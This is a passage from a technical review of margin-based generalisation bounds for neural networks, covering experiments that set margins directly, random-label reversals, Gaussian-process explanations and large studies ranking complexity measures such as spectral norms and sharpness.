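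Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals so that multiplying a layer's weights by a constant leaves every score unchanged. A more recent paper, *Position*, proves that training such a network with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay gives the same classifier at every step as training it with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably changing weight decay. The two runs have identical test error, but measures that depend on the sizes of the weights can differ between them by orders of magnitude. Doubling the weights of ten such layers multiplies the product of their spectral norms by 1,024 but leaves the margins unchanged. A bound that first rescaled these layers to a standard size would avoid this problem.

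### Exact errors of maximum-margin classifiers

For some distributions one can calculate the test error instead of bounding it. In *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019) assume that the inputs are Gaussian vectors with $p$ coordinates and that the probability of the label +1 depends on the input's component along one hidden direction. As $m$ and $p$ grow with a fixed ratio $\psi = p/m$, the maximum margin and the test error of the classifier that attains it converge to values determined by a small system of equations. The predictions match simulations with only a few hundred examples and features. Zeyu Deng and colleagues published similar formulas in the same year.

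The proof uses a comparison inequality due to Gordon, which replaces the large random matrix of inputs with a few random vectors. Applied to two round Gaussian clouds, one for each label, the same method gives a formula that we can evaluate by hand. Let the centres of the clouds lie at distance $r$ on either side of the origin, let every coordinate have variance 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the line through the centres. For large $m$, a weight vector of length 1 with minimum margin $\kappa$ exists at angle $c$ if

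$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\kappa - cr - Z)_+^2\big] \le \psi\,(1 - c^2),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The left side is the average squared amount by which examples fall short of the margin $\kappa$ if the classifier uses only the centres. The right side is how much of this shortfall it can make up by fitting the noise in the other directions. The maximum-margin classifier has the value of $c$ that allows the largest $\kappa$, and its test error is the probability that $Z$ exceeds $cr$.

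The table sets $r = 2$, for which the best possible classifier has a test error of 2.3%. The margin term, which is the middle term of Bartlett and Mendelson's bound, is $4\sqrt{\psi}/\kappa$ here.

| Features per example | Maximum margin | Test error | Margin term | Maximum margin, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 5.5% | 3.1 | cannot separate |
| 1 | 1.42 | 7.0% | 2.8 | 0.47 |
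| 5 | 2.69 | 11.3% | 3.3 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 4.78 | 21.3% | 3.7 | 4.36 |

The bound is vacuous in every row, and halving the constant would not change that. It also falls from 3.1 to 2.8 between the first two rows, even though the test error rises from 5.5% to 7.0%.

The last column explains much of the slack. With 20 features per example, a classifier can separate completely random labels with a margin of 4.36, which is 91% of the margin it reaches on the true labels. Its test error on random labels is 50%, and the inputs have practically the same length in both cases. Any valid bound proportional to $1/\theta$ must therefore be at least 50% for the random labels and at least 46% for the true ones, which is more than twice the actual error. In such high dimensions, most of the margin comes from fitting noise rather than signal.

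Montanari and colleagues likewise report that classical margin bounds give no insight into test error in the models they examine. They also find that adding features does not always increase test error. In a model that imitates a two-layer network with random first-layer weights, test error falls steadily as the network gets wider and is lowest when there are far more hidden units than examples. The formulas predict both increases and decreases in test error because they include the covariance of the features and its relation to the hidden direction, neither of which appears in a margin bound.

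## Experiments that set the margin of a network directly

In 2017, Bartlett and colleagues found larger normalised margins in networks trained on true labels than in networks trained on random labels. But they varied the labels and did not set the margins directly. Random labels make generalisation impossible and also force a network to use larger weights, which shrinks its normalised margins. Margins and test error would therefore move together even if neither affected the other.

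To isolate the margin's effect on test error, an experimenter has to set the margin and then measure the error. Standard training does not allow this because the size of the weights and the raw margins both change during training. Farhang and colleagues designed a training procedure that fixes both.

### A recipe for choosing the margin

The recipe has three steps:

1. Rescale every input to the same length. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and its length becomes $\sqrt{784} = 28$.
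2. Choose a target margin $\alpha$ and train with squared loss. With ten classes, the target score is $\alpha$ for the correct class and 0 for the other nine, so a network that reaches zero loss has a margin of exactly $\alpha$ on every training example.
3. After every update, rescale each weight matrix so that its Frobenius norm equals the square root of its number of rows.

The last step uses Nero, an optimiser that keeps each unit's incoming weight vector at length 1 and makes its entries sum to zero.

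The Frobenius-normalised margin is the margin divided by each layer's Frobenius norm, in units of the square root of the layer's number of rows, and by the input length, in units of the square root of the number of pixels. Under the recipe all of these factors equal 1, so the Frobenius-normalised margin is $\alpha$.

The recipe controls the spectrally normalised margin of the 2017 bound only loosely. A 5,000 × 5,000 matrix with a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{5{,}000} = 70.7$ can have a spectral norm anywhere from 1, if it stretches all directions equally, to 70.7, if it maps all but one direction to zero. The recipe therefore cannot guarantee how two networks will rank after spectral normalisation, so Farhang and colleagues had to measure the ranking.

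### Larger margins on random labels

Two networks, each with five layers of width 5,000 and about 79 million weights, were trained on 1,000 MNIST images, one with the true labels and the other with random ones.

The first pair of networks had no constraint on the weights. The target margin was 1 for the true labels and 10 for the random labels, so the random-label network had the larger raw margins. After spectral normalisation, most of the true-label network's margins were larger than the random-label network's, as in the 2017 experiments. The random-label network had a test accuracy of 8.3%. For the true-label network, the paper gives 81% in a figure caption and 88% in its appendix.

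In the second pair, Farhang and colleagues applied the full recipe and raised the random-label target to 100. Both networks fitted their training labels perfectly. This time the random-label network had larger margins even after spectral normalisation, but its test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing, compared with 81% for the true-label network. The raw margins differed by a factor of 100, so the random-label network could have the larger normalised margins only if its spectral complexity was less than about 100 times the true-label network's.

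The two networks have the same architecture and were trained on the same number of examples, with inputs of the same lengths. At every threshold $\theta$, a smaller share of the random-label network's normalised margins lies below it, so the 2017 bound is lower for that network. The theorem also covers data with random labels, where the test error is 90%, so unless the sample is unlucky, the bound for the random-label network is at least 0.9. The bound for the true-label network is higher still, although its test error is 19%, so its slack is at least 71 percentage points. In the arc-gv experiments, the same argument gave a lower bound on the slack of at most about four points.

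The spectral bound already exceeds 100% on networks of this kind. But the slack argument uses only the order of the margins, so the minimum of 0.9 would also apply to a version of the bound with better constants or logarithmic factors.

The comparison is deliberately unequal, since the true-label network had a target of 1 and the random-label network a target of 100. With the same target, the true-label network might have reached the larger margins. This doesn't weaken the argument that the bound is slack, because a bound has to hold for both networks however their margins came about. Because the targets differed, though, we can learn little from the experiment about networks trained in the usual way.

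### Twins with the same margins

In the reversal, the two networks were trained on different labels. Farhang and colleagues also built pairs of networks with almost the same margins on the same correctly labelled images.

The first kind of twin is also trained on an *attack set*, a group of extra examples with random labels. The ordinary network and its twin both had two layers and a width of 2,048, and they learned the same 500 MNIST images with the same target margin. The twin also had to fit 1,000 more images with random labels at that margin. On the 500 shared images, the normalised margins of both networks lay between about 0.630 and 0.633. Test accuracy was 81% for the ordinary network and 35% for its twin.

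A uniform convergence bound applies to the twin even though most of its training data are mislabelled. We can treat the 500 correct images as the sample, because the bound covers every network in the set, including one found with the help of other data. The twin has a test error of 65%, so its bound must be at least 0.65. A bound that uses only Frobenius norms, margins and the sample size, like those based on the work of Golowich and colleagues, has practically the same value for the ordinary network. That network has an error of 19%, so the bound exceeds its error by at least 46 points.

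The second kind of twin pairs a random network with a trained one. Farhang and colleagues drew random weights for a seven-layer network, with fixed Frobenius norms, until it classified a few images correctly. They then trained a second network by gradient descent to reproduce the first one's scores on those images. In every task the two sets of scores differed by less than 0.03%, so the margins were effectively identical. They repeated this 1,000 times for each width.

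The method works only for tiny training sets, because random guessing labels five two-class images correctly about once in 32 attempts, but 20 images only about once in a million. The training sets therefore had five images. When classifying the digits 0 and 1, the sampled and trained networks had clearly different average test accuracies at some widths. Similar differences appeared for other pairs of digits and for photographs of dogs and ships. Since the margins and norms match, Farhang and colleagues suggest that the differences may arise because the optimiser tends to reach some solutions rather than others.

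Later work shows that results from five images do not reliably carry over to larger problems. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimates how often random networks with two-valued weights reach each combination of training and test accuracy. It finds that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. Architecture also matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies products of weight matrices, a standard simplified model of a network. It proves that randomly drawn solutions that fit the data generalise worse as the matrices get wider and better as the number of matrices grows.

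### When margins do predict test accuracy

The same recipe gives the opposite result if the labels are correct and there is no attack set. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images in ten classes and changed the normalised margin in three ways:

- They varied the size of the initial weights and kept the target margin at 1.
- They varied the target margin and kept the initial weights the same, without constraining the norms during training.
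- They used the full recipe and varied the normalised margin itself.

In all three experiments, test accuracy rose with the normalised margin. The three curves nearly coincided when accuracy was plotted against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms.

This helps to explain an earlier finding by Mehta and colleagues that increasing the initial weights can reduce a network's test accuracy from good to chance. If the initial weights of both layers are ten times larger, and training changes their size only a little, the product of the norms is about 100 times larger. If the raw margin is still 1, the normalised margin is then about 100 times smaller.

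This evidence is stronger than a correlation between margins and accuracy across trained networks, because the experimenters set the margins. It is also narrower than the 2017 claim, because it covers only the Frobenius-normalised margin in one small network on one easy data set, and compares only networks that learned the same true labels.

### A model of typical networks

Worst-case theory does not explain why margins should matter in one set of experiments and not in the other. Farhang and colleagues therefore turned to a model of how a typical network behaves, the Gaussian process that describes the scores of a very wide network with random weights. Valle-Pérez and Louis used the same model for their bound.

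Suppose the weights of each of $\ell$ layers have a typical scale $\sigma$. Because ReLU networks multiply the scales of their layers, the scores have a typical size proportional to $\sigma^\ell$. Now keep only the networks that give every training image a score of exactly $\alpha$ or $-\alpha$, according to its label. Among these, the score of a new image follows a normal distribution

$$\mathcal{N}\left(\alpha\,C_1,\; \sigma^{2\ell}\,C_2\right).$$

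$C_1$ is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the new image is to each training image. $C_2$ measures how much the training images leave undetermined at the new image. Neither depends on $\alpha$ or $\sigma$.

The mean grows with $\alpha$ and the random part grows with $\sigma^\ell$, so the sign of the score depends on the ratio $\alpha/\sigma^\ell$, the model's normalised margin. The table gives the probability that a random network from the model misclassifies an image for which $C_1$ has the correct sign and the same size as $\sqrt{C_2}$.

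| Normalised margin | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Away from the training images, the output of a network with a small margin is mostly noise. As the margin grows, the noise becomes relatively smaller and the network approaches the mean prediction, so its test error approaches that of the mean prediction. That error is above zero because $C_1$ has the wrong sign on some images, where a larger margin makes a mistake more likely.

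The formula also explains the reversal. When a network is trained on random labels, $C_1$ combines those labels, so a large margin brings the network closer to a useless prediction. The attack set has a similar effect, since 1,000 of the 1,500 labels in the sum are random. In this model, the margin determines how closely a network follows the mean prediction, whose accuracy depends on the labels. Margins can therefore rank networks that learned the same labels but fail to rank networks that learned different ones.

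We can test the model without changing the margin by averaging the scores of $n$ independent networks, which divides the variance by $n$ and leaves the mean the same. This has the same effect as multiplying the normalised margin by $\sqrt{n}$, so an average of 100 networks with a margin of 0.1 should do as well as one network with a margin of 1.

Farhang and colleagues trained five-layer networks of width 2,048 to tell even digits from odd, using 1,000 images and target margins from 0.001 to 10. Test accuracy rose with both the target margin and the number of networks averaged. A single large-margin network was as accurate as an average of many small-margin ones. The curves for finite networks closely resembled those for samples from the Gaussian process.

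This affects *deep ensembles*, groups of networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. If every member has a large normalised margin, the model predicts that they will all compute nearly the same function and hardly disagree. Farhang and colleagues suggest training the members to small margins instead.

### From the average to a bound

*Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021) gives the theory behind this account. It shows that as the normalised margin of a very wide network grows, the network approaches a *Bayes point machine*, a single classifier that approximates the majority vote of a large collection of classifiers.

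They also tested the claim on finite networks with seven layers of width 1,000, using the same even-or-odd task. One network with a target of 100 had almost the same test error as the majority vote of 501 small-margin networks, and both had clearly lower test error than the individual small-margin networks.

The majority vote explains why one network does well, but PAC-Bayes bounds concern the error of a random member of the collection, so bounding the error of one network takes a further step. Bernstein and colleagues used a result from geometry about the classifiers' weight vectors. If a plane cuts the space of weight vectors in two, the side that contains the average vector holds at least $1/e$, or 36.8%, of the total probability. This holds for a broad family of distributions that includes the one needed here. So if the average classifier mislabels an image, at least 36.8% of the members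 mislabel it too. Its error is therefore at most $e \approx 2.72$ times the average error of the members.

The resulting bound for a training set of $m$ images is

$$\text{test error} \le e\left[1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\mathcal{A} + \ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ measures how surprising the training labels are to the Gaussian process. On the digit task this was almost ten times tighter than the corresponding bound from Bartlett and Mendelson's theorem, but both were vacuous. The bound for a random member was below 100%, and the factor of $e$ pushed the bound for the average above it. To stay below 100%, the exponent must be less than 0.46 per image, or 0.66 bits, when storing a random two-class label takes one bit.

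The margin does not appear in this formula and matters only because a large margin makes a single wide network behave like the average, to which the bound applies. Increasing the margin further leaves this bound unchanged, whereas it keeps lowering the bound in the classical theorems. A typical-case account can therefore agree with the experiments without giving a numerically useful margin bound. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (Bernstein, 2022) concludes that one should choose a wide network with a large normalised margin.

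All of these experiments are small. The main ones use fully connected networks and between 500 and 1,000 MNIST images, and the comparison with random sampling uses only five images. The reversal and the attack set are also adversarial, since no one would normally train a network to fit random labels with a margin of 100. These limitations hardly matter for a worst-case theorem, because one counterexample can show that it is loose. They matter more for the positive result, which would need to hold on larger data sets, with modern architectures and with the losses that practitioners use.

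### Networks that outgrow their data

Zhu and colleagues controlled how easily a network could enlarge its margins, rather than setting the margins directly. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 after randomly permuting 10% of the labels. A network that fits the wrong labels overfits, so its test error falls at first and later rises. They asked whether they could detect this turning point from the normalised margins.

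Their bound has a simple form. Write $L_\theta$ for the share of training examples whose margin, divided by an estimate of the network's maximum stretch, is below $\theta$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error} \le L_\theta + \frac{C}{\theta} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the architecture and stays the same throughout training. At a fixed threshold, only $L_\theta$ changes between passes through the data, so the bound rises and falls with it.

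With 50 channels per layer and 92,610 weights, the test error began to rise after about ten passes through the data, although the training error kept falling to zero. The smallest margins grew throughout training, while the largest ones grew until about the tenth pass and then shrank. The network could fit the remaining examples only by reducing its margins on the easy ones. At $\theta = 9.8$, $L_\theta$ reached its minimum at about the same time as the test error, so it would have indicated a good time to stop training.

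With 400 channels and about 5.8 million weights, the network was large enough to increase all its margins at once. The margins kept growing, but the test error rose after an early minimum. Zhu and colleagues call this Breiman's dilemma, after the arc-gv result. By the slack argument, the bound at the early minimum exceeds the test error there by at least the amount that the test error later rose.

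The number of weights alone does not determine which case occurs. The table shows where Zhu and colleagues found that training margins could predict how the test error would change. Mini-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Blank cells mark combinations for which they report no such comparison.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 100 channels | yes | | |
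| Convolutional, 400 channels | no | | |
| AlexNet | | yes | yes |
| VGG-16 | | no | yes |
| ResNet-18 | | no | yes |

ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, was too flexible for CIFAR-100 but not for the harder Mini-ImageNet. If all the margins increase throughout training, they may therefore have stopped tracking the test error, and checking for this requires no test data.

Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 9.8 used for the successful predictions because $L_\theta$ correlated best with the test error there, so the choice required knowing the test error. They also proposed fixing a share $q$ of the examples and tracking the margin $\theta_q$ that this share does not exceed. This version is easier to tune, and with $q = 0.95$ it located two separate dips in a 400-channel network's test error. But the bound includes $q$ itself, so at this setting it is at least 95% and only its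 trend is informative.

Margins can also show where test error has local minima but rank those minima in the wrong order. The test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had two local minima and was lower at the first, but the margins were larger across the whole distribution at the second.

The normalisation matters less than one might expect. Zhu and colleagues estimated the maximum stretch of their networks with a quick method that adds up absolute weights, which gave around $10^{17}$ for 100 channels and $10^{21}$ for 900, and with a more accurate calculation of the spectral norms, which gave about $10^3$ for both sizes. Both methods could predict the test error of small networks, because a constant factor only changes the appropriate threshold, and both failed for large enough networks. The more accurate estimate may extend the range of sizes for which margins are informative.

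*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why stopping early is useful even though margins are still growing. The researchers consider linear classifiers with more features than training examples, on data whose labels are partly random. They prove that if gradient descent stops early, a polynomial number of examples is enough for a test error close to the best possible. Any classifier that fits all the training labels can need exponentially many examples to do as well, including the maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent approaches if it keeps running.

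### Training methods that enlarge margins

Weight decay had not enlarged margins, and Bartlett and colleagues left open how to design a regulariser that would. Several methods have since added margins to the training objective. The loss in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) can enforce a margin at the input, at hidden layers or at the output. The paper reports good results compared with standard losses in several settings. On ImageNet, each training step took about 1.6 times as much computation as a step of ordinary training.

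The gains in ordinary accuracy tend to be modest. In *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an added margin term raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a 44-layer residual network from 93.22% to 93.83%, and that of a VGG network from 93.19% to 93.34%. The first difference is 61 of the 10,000 test images, less than two standard errors if the two networks' mistakes are independent. A larger network on CIFAR-100 gained more than one percentage point. Averaged over all data sets, the error fell by 2.67% of its previous value.

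Papers proposing such methods often cite the 2017 bound as justification. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) argues that if training pushes every margin above a chosen value, $L_\theta$ falls and the bound tightens. This follows only if the spectral complexity does not also grow, and it does grow when a network enlarges its margins by scaling up its weights. The random-label experiment shows that even a real increase in normalised margins need not come with lower test error. Better accuracy is therefore evidence for the training method, but not for the bound.

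The choice of optimiser also affects which margin grows. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), gradient descent favours a large margin relative to the length of the weight vector, Adam favours one relative to the largest single weight, and Muon favours one relative to a norm built from the layers' spectral norms. These results require a learning rate that shrinks over time and smooth networks with the same scaling property as ReLU networks. Each of two optimisers can therefore produce the larger margin by its own measure. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) cautions that such a preference does not by itself imply that one optimiser generalises better than another.

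Other experiments control only the size of the weights, which sets the denominator of the normalised margin. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data but begins to generalise only much later. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the weight norm fixed throughout training and found that this delay grew exponentially with the norm. Rescaling the weights only once changed the delay by no more than about 15%, because the optimiser soon brought the norm back to its usual path. Farhang and colleagues' recipe also rescales the weights after every update. The exponential growth appears in networks without normalisation layers. According to the grokking paper, fixing the total norm will probably make little difference in networks with such layers.

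## Studies that compare many trained networks

Farhang and colleagues set the margin of each network and then measured its test error. Most researchers instead train many networks in ordinary ways, varying settings such as the depth or the learning rate, and record each network's generalisation gap. They compare the gaps with a *complexity measure*, a number computed for each network that should be larger when the gap is larger. This may be a full bound, one part of a bound, or a quantity with no theorem to support it. Only the order of the values matters, so a bound of a million percent can do as well as a bound of 10%.

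The usual score is *Kendall's rank correlation*, written $\tau$. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and $\tau$ is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose four networks have gaps of 5, 8, 12 and 20 points, and their measures are 1, 3, 2 and 4. Only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If there are no ties, the measure puts a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs in the right order. At $\tau = -0.5$ this is a quarter of the pairs, so reversing the measure would give a better prediction.

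### Margins at several layers

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, measure margins inside the network as well as at its output. Cutting a network at a hidden layer splits it into two parts. The first part turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, and the second part classifies that list. The margin at the layer is the distance that $z$ would have to move before the prediction changed. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it by

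$$d = \frac{f_i(z) - f_j(z)}{\|\nabla f_i(z) - \nabla f_j(z)\|},$$

where $f_i$ is the score of the correct label and $f_j$ the best score of a wrong one. The numerator is the ordinary margin, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which it changes as $z$ moves. If the margin is 6 and falls by at most 3 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 2 units away.

This distance still depends on scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights before the layer by ten and dividing the weights after it by ten changes no decision but makes $d$ ten times larger. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide $d$ by the spread of $z$ over the training set, because the spread also grows tenfold. They leave out misclassified examples and summarise the distribution at each layer by its median, its quartiles and two values that mark its outer range. The input and three hidden layers give 20 numbers per network,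 and a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers predicts the gap.

They fitted the regression to three groups of networks: 216 nine-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. The table gives the adjusted $R^2$, the share of the variation in the gap that the regression accounts for, corrected for the number of inputs. The 2017 spectral bound does not apply directly to residual networks, so its row has only one entry.

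| Predictor | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins at four layers | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| The same, not divided by the spread | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Margins at the best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.73 | | |

The first row has an advantage because it uses 20 numbers per network, while the spectral row uses five. With only the best four of the 20 numbers, the $R^2$ for the convolutional networks was 0.89, still well above 0.73. On networks held out of the fit, the four-layer margins reached 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96, and the spectral margins reached 0.70.

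These held-out networks were similar to the others. Jiang and colleagues trained every configuration two or three times, so unless their splits kept the repeats together, most held-out networks had the same configuration as a network in the fitted group. Training error also varied, because they regularised some networks strongly enough to lower training accuracy in order to obtain small generalisation gaps, and trained some of the convolutional networks on data with 20% wrong labels. The regression's predictions may partly reflect how well a network fitted its training data, which the training error measures directly.

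Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) make a related claim in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*. They normalise a network and then compute its cross-entropy loss on the training data. Jiang and colleagues report that this loss correlates well with the loss on test data. With two labels, each example's loss depends only on its margin, so the normalised loss is another summary of the margin distribution. The relationship cannot hold for every way of training. Farhang and colleagues' network trained on random labels had the larger normalised margins, and so would have the lower normalised loss, but its test accuracy was no better than guessing.

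### Changing one setting at a time

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, evaluated over 40 generalisation measures. They trained every network until its training loss reached 0.01. By then, nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so training error varied little between them. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks on CIFAR-10. Repeating the experiment and adding SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000.

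A high $\tau$ over all the networks can be misleading. In these experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random would have $\tau = 0.36$. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compute $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting. They average over the groups for each setting, and then over the seven settings, to get a second score, $\Psi$. The depth measure has a $\Psi$ of only 0.11.

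The table shows selected results for CIFAR-10. The last four columns give the average $\tau$ when only the named setting changes. In these measures, the margin is the 10th percentile of the margins of the training examples.

| Measure | $\tau$, all networks | $\Psi$ | Depth | Dropout | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.07 |
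| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.14 |
| Product of spectral norms / margin | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.91 | −0.78 | −0.70 | −0.15 |
| Product of Frobenius norms / margin | −0.30 | 0.13 | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Path norm / margin | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 1 / margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.59 | 0.23 | −0.21 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

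The convolutional version of the spectral bound ranked the networks backwards under all seven settings, including batch size, optimiser and width. It ordered only 23% of all pairs correctly. Dividing the product of spectral norms by the margin made almost no difference. On SVHN, the bound's $\tau$ was −0.62.

Two of the reasons are fairly clear. Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps in these experiments, but a product of weight norms over more layers is usually larger. More dropout also usually reduced the gap, but it increased the weight norms.

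Jiang and colleagues tried to fix the depth problem by replacing the product, for a network of $\ell$ layers, with $\ell$ times its $\ell$-th root. This moved the correlation under changes of depth from −0.91 to +0.91. The other six correlations stayed the same, because the new measure ranks networks of the same depth in the same order as the old one. $\Psi$ was still negative, at −0.20.

The product of Frobenius norms divided by the margin ranked networks correctly when batch size, learning rate, optimiser or weight decay varied, but incorrectly when depth, dropout or width varied. The path norm was the only norm in the table whose correlation had the right sign for every setting, though that correlation was close to zero for dropout. The raw margin alone was a weak predictor, as expected, because it grows with the weights. The main text reports that larger raw margins go with smaller generalisation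 gaps, but an appendix table gives the same correlations with opposite signs.

All the networks trained on the same number of images, and the margin is chosen so that the same share of examples falls below it in each. A deeper network with a larger spectral measure therefore has a larger spectral bound. If it also has a lower test error, the bound is looser for it than for the shallower network.

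*Sharpness* did best. It depends on how far one can change the weights, each in proportion to its size and in the most harmful direction, before training accuracy drops by ten percentage points. A network that tolerates only small changes is sharp. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two points. This gave a $\tau$ of 0.71 and a $\Psi$ of 0.49, so sharpness did better than the noisy gap when one setting changed at a time, but not over all pairs.

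### Prediction and cause

A measure can predict the gap without influencing it, for example if a change of batch size lowers both the weight norms and the gap. To look for such common causes, Jiang and colleagues compared networks trained with the same values of up to two settings. They then calculated how much information the order of the measure's values still gives about the order of the gaps. The score, called *conditional mutual information*, is 0 if the first order gives no information about the second and 1 if it fully determines the second. They kept the lowest score over all choices of at most two settings.

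On this test, sharpness scored 0.054 and the raw margin 0.005. The true gap scored 0.050 with five points of noise and 0.164 with two. But the spectral bound, with distances measured from the initial weights, scored 0.056, slightly more than sharpness. The test ignores direction, so a measure that consistently predicts the wrong direction can score as high as one that predicts the right one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and count the spectral measure as informative even though its sign is the opposite of what the theory requires.

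The test is only weak evidence of causation because at least five of the seven settings still vary, and any of these could affect both the measure and the gap. Fixing all seven isn't possible because no differences would be left to explain. The test also assumes that the settings influence the gap only through some measure. Jiang and colleagues describe their controlled comparisons as a small step towards finding causes.

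Researchers can also test a measure by adding it to the training loss and seeing whether lowering it lowers the generalisation gap. But the extra term can make the network harder to train, and it may have no visible effect if ordinary training already keeps the measure low. Setting the margin directly, as Farhang and colleagues did, avoids some of these difficulties but has so far been tried only on small networks.

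Comparing a grid of trained networks can show whether a measure would help us choose between similar networks that fit their training data equally well, which is useful when there is too little data to hold some out. The comparison doesn't show that changing the measure would change the test error.

### Scoring the worst setting

An average over many settings can hide complete failures. Suppose measure A orders 80% of pairs correctly under each of 100 changes of setting, while measure B orders every pair correctly under 90 of those changes and every pair wrongly under the other ten. B has the better average, 90%, but a theory behind it must be missing something that matters in those ten cases. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part, so they score each measure by its worst result.

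Their unit of comparison is an *environment*, a change in one setting with all the others fixed, such as going from two layers to three. For each environment they trained ten networks with the old value and ten with the new one, and compared all 100 pairs. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN and varied the learning rate, depth, width, number of training examples and data set. In total they made about 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures.

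If two networks have almost the same generalisation gap, their measured order is close to random, so ranking them correctly means little. Jiang and colleagues had kept such pairs in 2019. Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the measurement noise, and then discarded environments with too few pairs left. Of 4,000 environments in which only width changed, 328 remained. The networks were all so large that width hardly affected the gap, so any earlier score for predicting the effect of width may largely reflect noise.

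Each of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it ordered every pair wrongly, so by the worst-case score no measure was better than a coin toss. The results for single settings were more informative:

- *Training set size.* Most measures correctly fell as the data grew. Some products of Frobenius norms rose instead, mainly in networks with two layers and a width of eight. Nagarajan and Kolter had found similar failures in much larger networks.
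- *Depth.* Most measures failed in most environments. One based on the noise that the weights tolerate did well when networks went from three layers to four, and failed completely from four to five.
- *Learning rate.* Measures based on norms did better than the others.

The worst-case score cannot improve as environments are added, and a single unusual environment can determine it. The 100 pairs in each environment come from only 20 networks, so they are far from independent. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the value that each measure's score stays below in 90% of environments, which is less sensitive to one bad case. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable by this standard.

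In both studies, spectral measures did poorly on average, and path norms and measures of tolerance to noise did better. Jiang and colleagues found several measures that predicted the effect of depth on generalisation on CIFAR-10, but Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance. Most of the networks in Jiang and colleagues' study used dropout, while those in Dziugaite and colleagues' study did not. A measure that predicts generalisation well for one collection of networks may not do so for another, even when the images are the same.

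### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that tested generalisation measures on networks the measures' designers had not seen. Entrants submitted code that takes a trained network and its training set and returns a number, and a server ran the code on hidden collections of networks. There were eight tasks, each with its own family of networks and set of images. Two were public, two supplied a running leaderboard, and four decided the winner. Within a task, nearly all the networks fitted the training set, but their test accuracies could differ by up to 20 percentage points.

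The organisers based the ranking on conditional mutual information, scaled from 0 to 100. If both orders of the gaps are equally common, a measure that orders 60% of pairs correctly scores 3, one that orders 80% correctly scores 28, and one that orders 90% correctly scores 53. A measure that orders only 20% correctly also scores 28.

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which multiplies two quantities. The first is how scattered the images of a class are at an early layer, relative to how far apart the classes are. The second is how often the network misclassifies the pixel-by-pixel average of two training images with the same label.

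They also entered two measures that use the layer margins of the 2018 study. One uses margins on blended images, and the other uses margins on training images with small changes, such as a different contrast or a left-right flip.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 (public) | SVHN (public) | Leaderboard, average of two | Final, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning measure | 0.0 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 22.9 |
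| Margins on blended images | 1.1 | 47.3 | 38.9 | 13.9 |
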